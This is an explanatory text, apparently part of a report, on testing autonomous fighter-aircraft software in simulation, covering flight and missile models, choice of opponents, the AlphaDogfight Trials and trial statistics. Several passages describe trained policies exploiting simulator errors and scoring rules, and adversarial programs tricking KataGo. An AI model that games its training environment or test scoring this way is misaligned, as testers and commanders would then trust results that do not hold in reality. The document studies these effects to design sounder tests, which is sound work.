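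Delay can make a message inaccurate by the time it arrives, even if it was correct when sent. If a fighter is flying at 300 metres per second, a position report that is two seconds old is wrong by 600 metres. The receiver can correct most of this error by assuming that the fighter kept flying straight at the same speed. But if the fighter began a 5 g turn just after the report, the corrected position is still wrong by about 100 metres after two seconds, and by much more after ten.

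### Decision, control and motion

Most simulators stop the clock while an agent computes its decision. In real flight, two fighters closing at 600 metres per second get 120 metres nearer during 0.2 seconds of computing, which is minor at long range but important in a gun fight. Testers can account for this by measuring the computing time on the aircraft's own computer and adding the same delay to each simulated command.

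The flight controller then carries out the decision. In BVR Sim, an agent can request a change of up to 45 degrees in heading, 80 metres in height and 80 metres per second in speed. A controller with separate settings for each aircraft type turns the request into movements of the control surfaces and throttle.

The motion model can be very crude. LWACS aircraft fly as if in a vacuum without gravity, and only horizontally. The next level up is a point-mass model, which treats the aircraft as a single point with forces on it:

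change in speed per second = (thrust − drag) / mass − g × sin(climb angle)

turn rate = g × √(n² − 1) / speed

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, and n is the load factor, the number of g that the aircraft pulls. At 300 metres per second and 5 g, the aircraft makes a level turn at about 9 degrees per second. The model includes the exchange of height for speed, which matters a lot in combat. But it leaves out the aircraft's rotation, so the simulated aircraft can switch instantly from a hard left turn to a hard right turn.

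A six-degree-of-freedom model adds rotation about three axes to movement in three directions, so the simulated aircraft has to roll before it can turn. Search uses such a model for the F-16, with 13 equations: three each for forces, turning moments, orientation and position, and one for the engine's delay in changing thrust. These models take their aerodynamic forces from tables of measurements or calculations. At extreme angles between the nose and the oncoming air, the flow separates from the wing, and the tables become unreliable or end. A program that extrapolates past the end of a table may give the simulated aircraft lift that a real one would not have.

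Models can also omit a force entirely. *FALCON-S* (2026) compares a new simulator for low-flying aircraft with JSBSim, a widely used flight model. The two agreed until the comparison included ground effect, the change in lift and drag close to the ground. The JSBSim set-up lacked this effect, and the results diverged clearly at a height of one metre. If both simulators had lacked it, they would have agreed and both been wrong. Ground effect matters when an aircraft lands, but not when it patrols at ten kilometres.

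### Missile flight and damage

The head-on example in the introduction used a missile with a constant average speed, which is the simplest model. It leaves out the main reason missiles miss at long range. The motor burns for only part of the flight, and afterwards the missile coasts and slows down. BVR Sim calculates its drag with the textbook formula:

drag = ½ × air density × speed² × drag coefficient × area

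A target dives to escape a missile because the denser air lower down slows the missile more quickly. A hypothetical missile weighs 100 kilograms once its fuel has gone, and has an area of 0.03 square metres and a drag coefficient of 0.5. At 900 metres per second and a height of ten kilometres, it loses about 24 metres per second of speed each second. Near sea level, where the air is three times as dense, it loses about 73. A simulation that keeps the missile's speed constant removes this effect and gives a policy no reason to learn to dive. The same happens if the simulated aircraft can't change altitude. Dantas and colleagues describe their simulation as high-fidelity, but they held every aircraft at a constant altitude in their two-against-two fights, and they say that the results don't yet support claims about three-dimensional combat.

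The missile also needs a rule for steering. The usual one is proportional navigation:

sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

If the direction from missile to target stays fixed while the distance shrinks, the two will collide, so the missile turns to stop that direction from rotating. Under proportional navigation, its sideways acceleration is N times the closing speed times the rate of rotation in radians per second, where N is a constant, often between 3 and 5. With N at 4, a closing speed of 1,200 metres per second and a rotation of 1 degree per second, the missile must pull about 8.5 g.

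Real long-range missiles do more than follow plain proportional navigation. For example, they may climb into thin air first. Sun and Tan compared plain proportional navigation with a multi-stage rule that included such a climb, in a shot from 30 kilometres at an F-16 flying straight. The multi-stage missile arrived after 28 seconds instead of 36, and at Mach 1.71 instead of 1.35. They present this single case as a sanity check, since the detailed records no longer exist. Still, an eight-second difference is significant for an aircraft that may have to keep supporting its missile.

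Detailed equations don't help much if the numbers in them are guesses. Real missile performance is secret, so *BVR Gym* uses public estimates and cites Wikipedia's page on the AIM-120.

When the missile reaches the target, most simulators look up a probability of kill, the chance that one launched weapon destroys its target under stated conditions. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and destroys the target if the number is lower than that probability. In LWACS the probability is 1 until the missile has flown 50 kilometres, then falls to 0 at 80 kilometres. The curve doesn't account for what the target is doing, so a target in a hard turn is as likely to be destroyed as one flying straight if the missile has flown the same distance. A more detailed model calculates how close the missile passes, when its fuse goes off and what the fragments hit.

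Drawing the result for each of two missiles separately can also mislead. If each has a 70% chance of hitting, independent draws give a 91% chance that at least one hits. If one decoy would fool both, the true figure is closer to 70%, and the simulator overstates the benefit of firing in pairs.

### Scoring

The last part of the step scores the situation. *Multi-Agent Simulation for AI Behaviour Discovery in Operations Research* (Papasimeon and Benke, 2021) gives three formulas for judging whether one aircraft has got behind another, none of which counts kills or losses. Suppose the blue aircraft is 80 degrees round from the red aircraft's tail, points 20 degrees away from the red aircraft, and has the ideal distance and speed. The first formula gives blue a score of 1 because both angles are at most 90 degrees. The second, which falls gradually as the angles grow, gives 0.72. The third gives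 0 because it requires a position suitable for firing, with the first angle at most 60 degrees.

The rule for ending a trial also limits what the trial can test. LWACS stops its scenarios at the first hit or after ten minutes, which is too early to show whether the patrol would run out of missiles.

### Fidelity against speed

More detail makes each trial slower. Sun and Tan timed a faster C++ version of BVR Sim on a desktop computer, using F-16s that carried six missiles each. The last column is calculated from their figures.

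| Fight | Decision steps per second | Simulated seconds per real second | Time to run a 20-minute patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 261 | 104 | 12 seconds |
| 2 against 2 | 144 | 57 | 21 seconds |
| 4 against 4 | 88 | 35 | 34 seconds |
| 6 against 6 | 51 | 20 | 59 seconds |
| 8 against 8 | 42 | 17 | 71 seconds |
| 10 against 10 | 55 | 22 | 54 seconds |

The speed of the largest fight varied so much between repeats (55 steps per second, plus or minus 39) that it means little that this fight appears faster than the one before it. An 8-against-8 fight has eight times as many aircraft as a duel and ran about six times slower. A detailed radar model could scale much worse, because the program may have to check every aircraft against every other one, which takes 2 checks for two aircraft and 240 for sixteen.

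The boundary patrol has six aircraft, so each trial might take about 30 seconds. Running 30,000 trials one after another would take about ten days. With models 20 times slower, the same trials would take nearly seven months.

One way to speed up a simulation is to run the detailed model in advance and train a fast substitute on the results. According to *ASA* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2022), the Brazilian air force's simulation group used more than 50,000 simulated missile launches to train a neural network that estimates a missile's maximum launch range without simulating its flight. The network reproduces any errors in the missile model and adds some of its own, especially for launches unlike those in its training data.

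Sun and Tan also tested whether a policy still works when the aircraft model changes. They trained it only on the F-16, then had it fly the F-15, F/A-18, F-22 and F-4N in 960 fights per aircraft against a fixed scripted opponent. It won 45.5% of the fights on these four aircraft, but that figure is hard to interpret without the experiment's other results.

| What flew the aircraft | Wins on the F-16 | Average wins on the other four |
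|---|---|---|
| F-16-trained policy, with each aircraft's own controller settings | 52.8% | 45.5% |
| The same policy, with F-16 controller settings in every aircraft | 53.1% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on all five, with each aircraft's own settings | 65.9% | 52.7% |
| Scripted rules ("Rule A") | 31.9% | 17.1% |

The policy kept most of its success on unfamiliar aircraft, but only when the flight controller suited the aircraft. On the F-22, it won 80% of fights with controller settings suited to that aircraft and none with the F-16's settings. Testers who ran good mission software on a badly matched flight controller could therefore conclude that the software was useless. Win rates also varied widely around the average, from 22% on the F/A-18 to 80% on the F-22. The scripted rules also did best on the F-22, so part of that variation comes from the airframe.

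This is good evidence that controller settings should be modelled carefully. It is weaker evidence about how well policies transfer in general, because only overall win rates are available from the experiment and all five aircraft are models in the same simulator. BVR Sim also models electronic warfare, communications, terrain, weather and countermeasures incompletely, so the experiment can't show how the policy would cope with them.

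Work on small drones suggests that some parts of a simulation need more detail than others. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) reports that training with a more realistic wind structure made very little difference to how robust the policies were. It attributes the remaining gap between simulation and reality to the vehicle model, including the motors, sensor noise and delays. *DiffAero* (2025) finds that quadrotor policies learn faster and more steadily on a point-mass model than on a full flight model. Jets have different aerodynamics, so neither result settles how much detail a combat aircraft model needs, but testers can run the same comparisons.

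Engineers can also make up for an imperfect model by varying it. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a flight model that fitted data from three flights only moderately well, with no correlation above 0.8. The developers randomised the model during training so that the policy learned to fly a range of slightly different aircraft, and the policy worked in real flight. The study concludes that training needs robustness more than accuracy. Testing is more demanding, because the air force needs to know how the software will behave on the aircraft it is buying. Testers can still use the method by running each trial with several plausible values for a quantity such as missile drag. If the patrol passes with all of them, the uncertainty about drag doesn't matter much to the claim.

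### AFSIM, JSBSim and ACE0

AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, is the US government's main framework for simulating whole missions. DSIAC's *Models and Tools*, a Defense Department catalogue, lists its main users as the department's acquisition, operations analysis and research communities. Analysts build aircraft, sensors, weapons and communications from components, and each component can be a detailed physical model or a simple table of effects. The Air Force Research Laboratory handout *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022) lists track fusion, electronic warfare and a "fog of war" among the framework's features, so an agent can act on what its side has detected instead of the simulation's true state. The same scenario can run unattended or in real time with people taking part.

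Those features make AFSIM suitable for studying tracks, messages and command in the patrol. It can also be used for training. *Simulation for Artificial Intelligence Modeling and Assessment* describes how Southwest Research Institute used AFSIM's newly added Python support to generate training data for a pilot's decision aid and then run the aid inside the simulation. AFSIM is free to the US government and its defence contractors, but researchers elsewhere often can't get it, which is partly why Brazil built its own simulator.

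The JSBSim reference manual describes a much narrower program, a lightweight six-degree-of-freedom model of how aircraft fly and respond to their controls. Users describe an aircraft's aerodynamics, engines and control system in text files, and anyone can inspect or change the code. JSBSim has no graphics, and larger simulators often include it as their flight model. *BVR Gym* and BVR Sim both do this, and add their own missiles, opponents and scoring. A simulator that uses JSBSim can therefore model flight realistically but still have a very unrealistic radar.

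ACE0 is a simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. It is unrelated to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that flew software on the X-62A. Papasimeon and Benke built ACE0 to try out methods for discovering tactics before anyone spends money on using them in a large simulator. Its models are deliberately simple. Researchers could build basic agents in it after one or two days of tutorials, whereas the group's production simulators typically need a two-week course. The main example is a single manoeuvre in which one aircraft gets behind another and stays there. A good result in ACE0 is a reason to try a method elsewhere, but it gives almost no evidence about combat. Papasimeon and Benke also warn that a method that works in ACE0 may take too much computing time in a more complex simulator.

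Developers can use a fast simulator for training and a detailed one for testing if the two can exchange data. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a Norwegian system that uses standard protocols to link learning software to other simulators, so that an agent can learn in one simulator and fly in another with a different level of fidelity.

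### Choosing fidelity for the patrol's four claims

The testers don't have to use the same models for each of the patrol's four claims.

Whether the patrol holds the boundary depends mostly on which side detects the other first and whose missiles arrive with enough energy. Testers need a radar model that accounts for viewing angle, missiles that slow down with drag, and aircraft that lose speed when they climb or turn hard. A point-mass flight model is probably good enough if its limits match the real aircraft's. Shots that reach equally far at every altitude are a sign that the missile model is too simple. Testers can also replace one simple model at a time with a detailed one and rerun the same trials. If the patrol holds the boundary in 92% of trials with constant-speed missiles and 74% with missiles that slow down, the constant-speed model inflated the first result.

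The details of flight matter much less for shots at the friendly fighter or the airliner. For these, the simulator must allow labels to be wrong, tracks to swap, approvals to arrive late and missiles to home on the wrong aircraft. In many simple programs, a missile follows its assigned target until it hits or runs out of energy, so it could never turn towards the friendly fighter. With the wrong model, the count of prohibited events stays at zero however difficult the trials become, and testers could mistake this for success. They can check the simulator by swapping the labels of the airliner and an intruder by hand, then ordering the patrol to fire at the intruder. The simulator should record a shot at the airliner, and if it doesn't, its earlier counts of zero can't be used as evidence that the aircraft is safe.

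Testing whether an aircraft stays in its assigned airspace requires the most detailed flight model. In a point-mass model without wind, an aircraft flying towards the edge at 300 metres per second needs 1.9 kilometres to turn away at 5 g, so it stays inside if it starts the turn two kilometres out. With one second to roll into the turn and a 50-metre-per-second wind towards the edge, it needs about 2.7 kilometres. A typical reported drift for an aircraft that has lost GPS is 0.8 nautical miles an hour, which adds about half a kilometre over a 20-minute patrol. The aircraft then needs 3.2 kilometres, so software that passed every trial with the simple model could regularly leave its airspace. The flight records may reveal the problem before the testers build a better model. If the simulated aircraft switches from a hard left turn to a hard right turn within one time step, or often turns back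 just short of the edge, the result depends on agility that the real aircraft may not have.

Holding fire after a lost link depends mainly on timing, so a crude flight model is enough. The testers should run the real message-handling code under all the link failures that the claim lists, and the time between decisions must be much shorter than the three-second limit. If the simulated software decides only every five seconds, as in the Brazilian experiments, it can never fire between decisions, so a fault that would cause a launch 3.5 seconds after the last message may never appear. Testers can detect a poor link model by checking the message log. If the only gaps longer than three seconds are the ones they scheduled, the trials contain none of the accidental link losses that a real patrol would have.

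## Choosing the opponents and checking for tactics that work only in the simulator

If the patrol holds the boundary in 92% of trials, that figure applies only to the intruders in those trials, even if the simulator models the radar, missiles and link well. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, compared versions of a dogfighting program from Lockheed Martin by flying each one 100 times against each of three opponents. Whether version 7 or version 11b did better depended on the opponent. Against an opponent trained to shoot aggressively, version 7 had 46 more wins than losses and version 11b had 36 more. Against the other two opponents, 11b's margin was better by 12 and 13.

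### What each kind of opponent reveals

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in one-against-one gun fights. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest and supplied practice opponents, which *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level. "Rosie" made small changes of height and speed at set times. "BUD FSM" was a state machine that recognised the stage of the fight and picked a scripted response.

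Scripted opponents like these are easy to run, repeatable, and good at exposing basic faults. When the software loses to one, testers can usually find out why. But a policy that trains against a script can learn to exploit its fixed behavior. If the scripted intruder always evades to the left, the policy may learn to aim left, and its high score will be weak evidence of how well it would do against an intruder that goes right.

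A learned opponent can find weaknesses that no programmer thought of, but training one takes a lot of computing. Some parts of Lockheed Martin's program took up to a month to train. If the training fails, the opponent will perform poorly and the patrol being tested will look unbeatable, so testers should first check that the opponent can beat some other competent software.

In self-play, the agent trains against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent near its own level, but the copies share its blind spots. If no copy ever attacks from low altitude, the agent gets no practice at defending against that. Self-play can also cycle, with each new version beating the last one but losing to an older one. DeMay and colleagues' laboratory dealt with this by keeping a pool of past versions and training the newest against all of them, the stronger ones more often. It ranked them with Elo ratings,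 the system used in chess. A single rating for each version can hide cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, all three end up with the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even fight between any two of them.

Varied opponents make such gaps less likely. Pope and colleagues used self-play and thirty other opponents, including imitations of rival teams' programs, and gave the agent more fights against those that were hard for it to beat. They also tracked its results against each opponent separately. For example, one opponent often forced the agent to crash into the ground, which showed that the agent needed better low-altitude tactics. Running 1,000 patrol trials against each of thirty opponents would take the ten days of computing estimated earlier. Thirty opponents from one team may still be less varied than their number suggests.

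Human pilots can change their plan after one bad fight and try things that nobody programmed, but they are scarce and can't fly faster than real time. Toubman's study of simulated opponents, described below, took 17 pilots and three days to produce 33 recorded fights. Pilots in a simulator also risk nothing, and they may fly their own air force's tactics rather than an enemy's.

### When the opponent adapts

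This invented comparison gives the share of trials in which each of two versions of the patrol software holds the boundary. Version C fires at 60 kilometres, while version D waits until 45.

| Intruders | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted: fly straight at the boundary | 97% | 90% |
| Scripted: split up and approach from both ends | 95% | 88% |
| Scripted: one distracts the patrol while the other crosses | 93% | 86% |
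| **Average against scripts** | **95%** | **88%** |
| Trained against this version of the patrol | 35% | 78% |

Against the scripted intruders alone, C passes the 90% mark and D does not. Testers find C's weakness when they freeze the software and train an opponent to beat it. The opponent learns to approach to 60 kilometres and flee as soon as C fires. The missile in the introduction's example could catch a fleeing target only from within 47 kilometres, so C's shots fall short. After four shots the patrol has no missiles left, and the intruders cross.

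Which version is better depends on the share of intruders, q, that adapt like the trained one. C holds the boundary in 95 − 60q per cent of fights and D in 88 − 10q per cent. The two are equal at q = 0.14, so D is better if more than about one intruder in seven adapts. An enemy that can choose its tactics will choose the ones that work, which is a reason to give the lowest figure in each column more weight than the average.

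Something similar happened in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human, and the program won more than 97% of the games. It won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing well. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help, and it still worked after KataGo had trained to defend against it. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025), a critique of autonomous combat aircraft by US Air Force officers, wrongly attributes the 97% success rate to amateur players.

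The 35% in the table is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The trained opponent could fight the same unchanging software thousands of times, while a real enemy would get few attempts and lose aircraft making them. An enemy who obtained a copy of the software could come much closer to that result. Testers should also look at how the trained opponent wins, since it may be exploiting a fault in the simulator rather than in the patrol.

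### The Brazilian two-against-two study

The beyond-visual-range study by Dantas and colleagues was careful, but it left much open because all its opponents followed scripts. As the introduction described, the researchers replaced one node of a behaviour tree with a learned policy and rewarded the team for pointing at opponents that were pointing away. They chose a team reward after informal tests in which agents with individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered.

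Each fight began head-on at 25,000 feet, with the two sides 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. All four aircraft were F-16s with six missiles each. In one set-up, the blue leader used the learned policy, while its wingman and both opponents followed rules written by experts. In the other, both blue aircraft shared a policy. The fight ended when any aircraft was lost, or when a more urgent node of the tree took over, such as the one that reacts to threats. The training therefore covered the approach and the attack but little of what happens when an opponent shoots back.

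Dantas and colleagues trained four standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each from five random starts, because a single run can do well by luck. PPO earned the highest reward in both set-ups. SAC learned steadily but levelled off lower, TD3 improved early and then got worse, and A2C hardly improved. PPO and SAC also had the shortest fights. The researchers interpret short fights with high rewards as decisive wins rather than early losses. That is plausible, but a fight ends when either side loses an aircraft, and the reward doesn't measure winning. They report no win rates, so the results don't show which algorithm would win most often.

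Brazilian fighter pilots then watched recordings of the PPO policy and recognised mutual support and adaptive targeting from their own training. They gave opinions rather than scores, and had no recordings of the hand-written rules for comparison.

The group acknowledges that the fights were planar and that the opponents did not adapt, so the policy may have fitted itself to a predictable enemy. It also acknowledges that it did not compare the policy's behaviour with flight data or run the experiment on an aircraft's own software or hardware. In *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023) had planned self-play and fights against real pilots, and the newer study still lists self-play as future work.

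### Checking that simulated opponents behave realistically

The behaviour of a simulated opponent is a model, so testers need evidence that it is good enough. Toubman designed a way to get such evidence for opponents that fighter pilots train against, to find out whether those generated by machine learning were as good as those that professionals write by hand.

Professionals had already written four behaviour models, each controlling four red aircraft in a different starting formation. Toubman generated a counterpart to each one with a method that tries out combinations of rules and favours those that win. In his early versions, a red aircraft that was attacking one opponent while under attack from another would flip back and forth between attack and defence. This may have worked well in unattended simulations, but no human would fly that way. He changed the method to produce state machines,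 like the professionals' models.

Teams of four Dutch F-16 pilots then fought both kinds of opponent in a simulator, without knowing which was which. Five other F-16 pilots, all qualified weapons instructors, watched recordings and rated nine statements from 1 to 5, such as "Red air's behaviour was intelligent".

The usual statistical test is the wrong one for comparing these ratings. It is based on the assumption that the two are the same, and a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption. Suppose the patrol holds the boundary in 9 of 10 fights against one opponent model and 6 of 10 against another. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.30, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference is not statistically significant, but the true rates could easily be 30 percentage points apart.

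The starting assumption in an equivalence test is that results against two opponent models differ by at least some margin. The test shows equivalence if there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. Toubman used two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is clearly above the bottom of the margin and the other for whether it is clearly below the top. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With 1,000 fights against each opponent model and success rates of 90% and 88%, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. The test then shows equivalence within a margin of 5 points, but not within 3.

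Toubman found equivalence on six of the nine statements. Here are three of the nine, reworded.

| What the red aircraft did | Hand-written | Generated | Margin | 90% interval for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced the pilots to change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | ±0.80 | −0.64 to 0.21 | Equivalent |
| Threatened the pilots while they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | ±0.80 | −0.87 to −0.03 | Undecided |
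| Came close enough to affect the pilots' tactics | 3.18 | 3.92 | ±1.00 | −1.25 to −0.23 | Different |

In the middle row, the interval reaches beyond the margin, so the data don't support accepting the generated opponents as equally threatening. A tester who used only an ordinary test might still do so, because its p-value of 0.077 is not significant. On the two statements with a clear difference, the assessors saw the behaviour more often in the generated opponents, which Toubman takes as a sign that these opponents were more challenging.

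He calls the result moderate evidence that the generated models are valid for training. There were only five assessors, they agreed only moderately, and some found the statement about realistic flight unclear. He also calculated each margin from the spread and number of the ratings, not from how large a difference would matter, and a margin of 0.8 is generous on a five-point scale. The result is less useful for testing the patrol, because a model can match the opponents that Dutch professionals wrote for training without matching the pilots of a particular enemy.

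### How training exploits gaps in the simulator

Every simulator has errors. If a programmer writes a tactic without reference to the simulator, those errors are about as likely to help the tactic as to hurt it. Training tends to favor tactics that the errors help, because it searches for whatever scores best in the simulator, and a tactic can score well either by being good or by benefiting from an error.

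Suppose there are 100 tactics that would each win half of their real fights. The simulator's estimate of each win rate is off by a random amount, typically 5 percentage points, but is right on average. The best-looking of the 100 will then appear to win about 62% of its fights. With 10,000 tactics to choose from, the best will appear to win about 69%. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, but the wider search finds larger errors. A simulator accurate enough for testing hand-written rules may therefore be too inaccurate for testing a policy trained in it.

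The rules used in training can also teach a policy bad tactics. Lockheed Martin's engineers gave the aircraft ten times their normal health for part of the training to make fights last longer and include more shooting. In the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, their agent tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to gain a better position for the next pass, but it often didn't survive long enough to make that pass. Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra health had taught it to value future position over immediate damage.

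### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A program from Heron Systems, a small company, won that final in August 2020. It had shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. The program turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, and won all five fights. It made 15 valid gun attacks and he made none.

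The contest's rules for damage help to explain the tactic. There were no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose. With the distance d in feet, the rate was

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

An attack from 1,000 feet therefore did damage twice as fast as one from 2,000. The formula has no term for debris, which can destroy an aircraft that shoots down another at close range. US training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, so Banger had little chance to practise them. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander says a human is unlikely to hit with a head-on shot, with about three seconds to aim, fire and avoid the other aircraft.

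The agents also received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without sensor noise. Browne and colleagues object that this skipped the problem of perception and gave the agents an advantage the human lacked. The second objection is only partly fair, because DeMay and colleagues say they designed the pilot's virtual-reality display to match the agent's information, and it included the opponent's distance, closing speed and relative height. Unlike the program, though, Banger had to read those numbers while flying.

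People drew different conclusions. DARPA's acting deputy director said at the opening of the competition that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use, according to the Center for Public Integrity. FedScoop reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, welcomed the effort but warned against over-hyping it. The Navy commander noted that the program had perfect information and felt no physical strain at 9 g, but its aim and its management of speed and height still impressed him.

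The commander's view seems about right. The trials are strong evidence that a learned program can aim and manoeuvre extremely well when it is given its opponent's exact position, but almost no evidence that it could find or identify an opponent. Five wins is also a small sample, because a program with a true win rate of 55% against this pilot would win all five about one time in twenty. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so the result didn't depend on one program. Banger changed his tactics for the last fight and survived longer, and nobody knows how he would have done after fifty fights.

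### Testing whether a winning tactic depends on the simulator

Varying the simulator, as described earlier for missile drag, can also expose tactics that depend on its errors. A sound tactic should become only a little less successful, while one that depends on an error may stop working. In the AlphaDogfight rules, the edge of the cone was one degree from its centre. If the reported position were always 50 feet to one side of the real one, an agent that aimed at it perfectly would do almost no damage, because its opponent would be outside the cone at any distance under about 2,900 feet. Running the trials with position errors of 10, 20 and 50 feet would show how much of Heron's success came from exact information.

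Very small changes can reverse the result of a single fight. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks gave outputs that differed by around a millionth on different graphics processors. At 50 decisions a second, these differences accumulated and turned some wins into losses. The engineers responded by rounding the networks' inputs and outputs. A change in the success rate over hundreds of fights is a warning sign, but one reversed result by itself is not, because a close fight can go either way. Testers should include trials on the type of computer the aircraft will carry.

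Testers can learn what the software relies on by hiding information from it. Dantas and colleagues did this in the second half of the Brazilian study, with networks that imitated a pilot's climb and dive onto a ground target, using 30 recorded simulator flights. They first gave the networks sixteen measurements, then removed the nine that an aircraft has to estimate or compute, such as speeds and accelerations. The share of the variation in the pilot's commands that the networks could explain fell from 73% to 32% for a simple network, but only from 97% to 67% for one with a memory of recent moments. The experiment had one pilot and no opponent, so it doesn't show how much a combat policy's performance would drop. For the patrol, testers could withhold the intruders' speeds, or let tracks drop out for ten seconds, and compare success rates.

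Moving the software to another simulator tests many assumptions at once. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained agents in their own simulator and connected them to VR-Forces, a commercial simulator that many defence organisations use. The agents won 80% of ten-against-ten fights against a fixed mix of opponents in the original simulator. The paper demonstrates the connection but gives no win rate for VR-Forces, so it doesn't show whether the tactics still worked there. Either VR-Forces can calculate how the aircraft move, or the original simulator can do so and send VR-Forces the positions. Only the first method tests whether a tactic depends on the original flight model. Different simulators can also share a component. The AlphaDogfight Trials, *BVR Gym*, BVR Sim and Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator all use JSBSim,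 so a tactic that exploits an error in JSBSim could work in all of them.

Finally, pilots should review the wins as well as the losses, because a tactic that exploits the simulator will appear among the wins. Pilots tend to prefer what they know. According to *Simulation for Artificial Intelligence Modeling and Assessment*, they voted an AlphaDogfight agent that followed their doctrine the most trustworthy, rather than the agent that won. If testers ask only whether the flying looks right, pilots may reject a good new tactic or accept a familiar-looking one that wins by exploiting the simulator. Asking why the opponent lost and whether the same thing would happen in a real aircraft is more useful. For Heron's wins, a pilot might answer that the attacker would have flown into the debris. The testers can then add debris to the simulator and run the fights again.

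## Running enough trials and searching for rare failures

Two trials of the same patrol against the same opponents can end differently because radar noise, lost messages and the random draw for each missile hit vary between them, so any success rate is an estimate. The simplest way to estimate it is random sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws each trial's conditions at random from the scenario space, in proportions the testers have agreed on, and the testers count the results.

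### How precise a success rate is

Suppose the patrol holds the boundary in 620 of 1,000 random trials with jamming. The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate p, measured in n trials, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here the square root is about 0.015, so the interval runs from 59% to 65%. If the testers repeated the whole set of 1,000 trials many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The pass mark for each condition is 75%, so this software clearly fails and running more trials would waste time.

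The result is less clear if the patrol holds the boundary in 910 of 1,000 trials overall. That is above the 90% pass mark, but the interval runs from 89.2% to 92.8%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many trials. With 3,640 successes in 4,000, the interval would run from 90.1% to 91.9%, and the patrol would pass.

The interval allows only for chance. If the simulated missiles fly too far, extra trials give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

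### When nothing goes wrong

The formula breaks down for prohibited events that never occur in the trials. With p = 0, it gives an interval of zero width, as if 1,000 clean trials proved that the event was impossible. Testers can instead ask how high the true rate could be before a clean set of trials became surprising. If the true rate is p, one trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

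n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

So 1,000 trials without a shot at the friendly fighter or the airliner can't by themselves rule out a rate as high as 0.3%, though the true rate may be far lower. At 0.3%, the chance of at least one such shot in 500 real engagements is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%.

The table shows how many trials without a failure are needed to support lower limits, and how long those trials take if each is a 10-minute, two-against-two fight. Sun and Tan's simulator runs such a fight about 57 times faster than real time.

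| Limit on the true rate | Clean trials needed | Time on one process | Time on 1,000 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 hours | half a minute |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 days | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 year | 9 hours |

An air force can afford to run a thousand processes, so even the last row of the table is practical at this level of detail. With models 20 times slower, those trials would take a week. Much lower limits on the failure rate would take too many trials to verify. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the software that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft, notes that measuring a one-in-a-billion event takes billions of simulated encounters.

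*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that "95% confidence" here means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, which testers can only calculate with Bayesian statistics, by combining the trial results with a prior, meaning what they believed about the rate beforehand.

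Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose the testers start 90% confident that the patrol's true rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The worst case is then a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. About 8,300 clean trials would make them 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, compared with 30,000 in the table. But if they start only 50% confident, they need about 32,700. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that the method could make the testing of self-driving cars feasible if confidence is already fairly high. For a new combat policy, it is hard to see what would justify starting at 90%.

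### Covering many factors at once

Three million trials without a failure support an upper limit on the average failure rate across the mix of conditions tested. A combination of conditions that comes up once in 10,000 trials gets only about 300 of them, and 300 trials without a failure can't support a limit below 1% for that combination.

A grid that includes every combination would take too long to run. With 20 factors and four settings each, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a thousand processes would need some 360 years to run each one once. Each extra factor multiplies the number of combinations by four.

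A designed experiment uses a small, carefully chosen subset. Here is one for three factors with two settings each.

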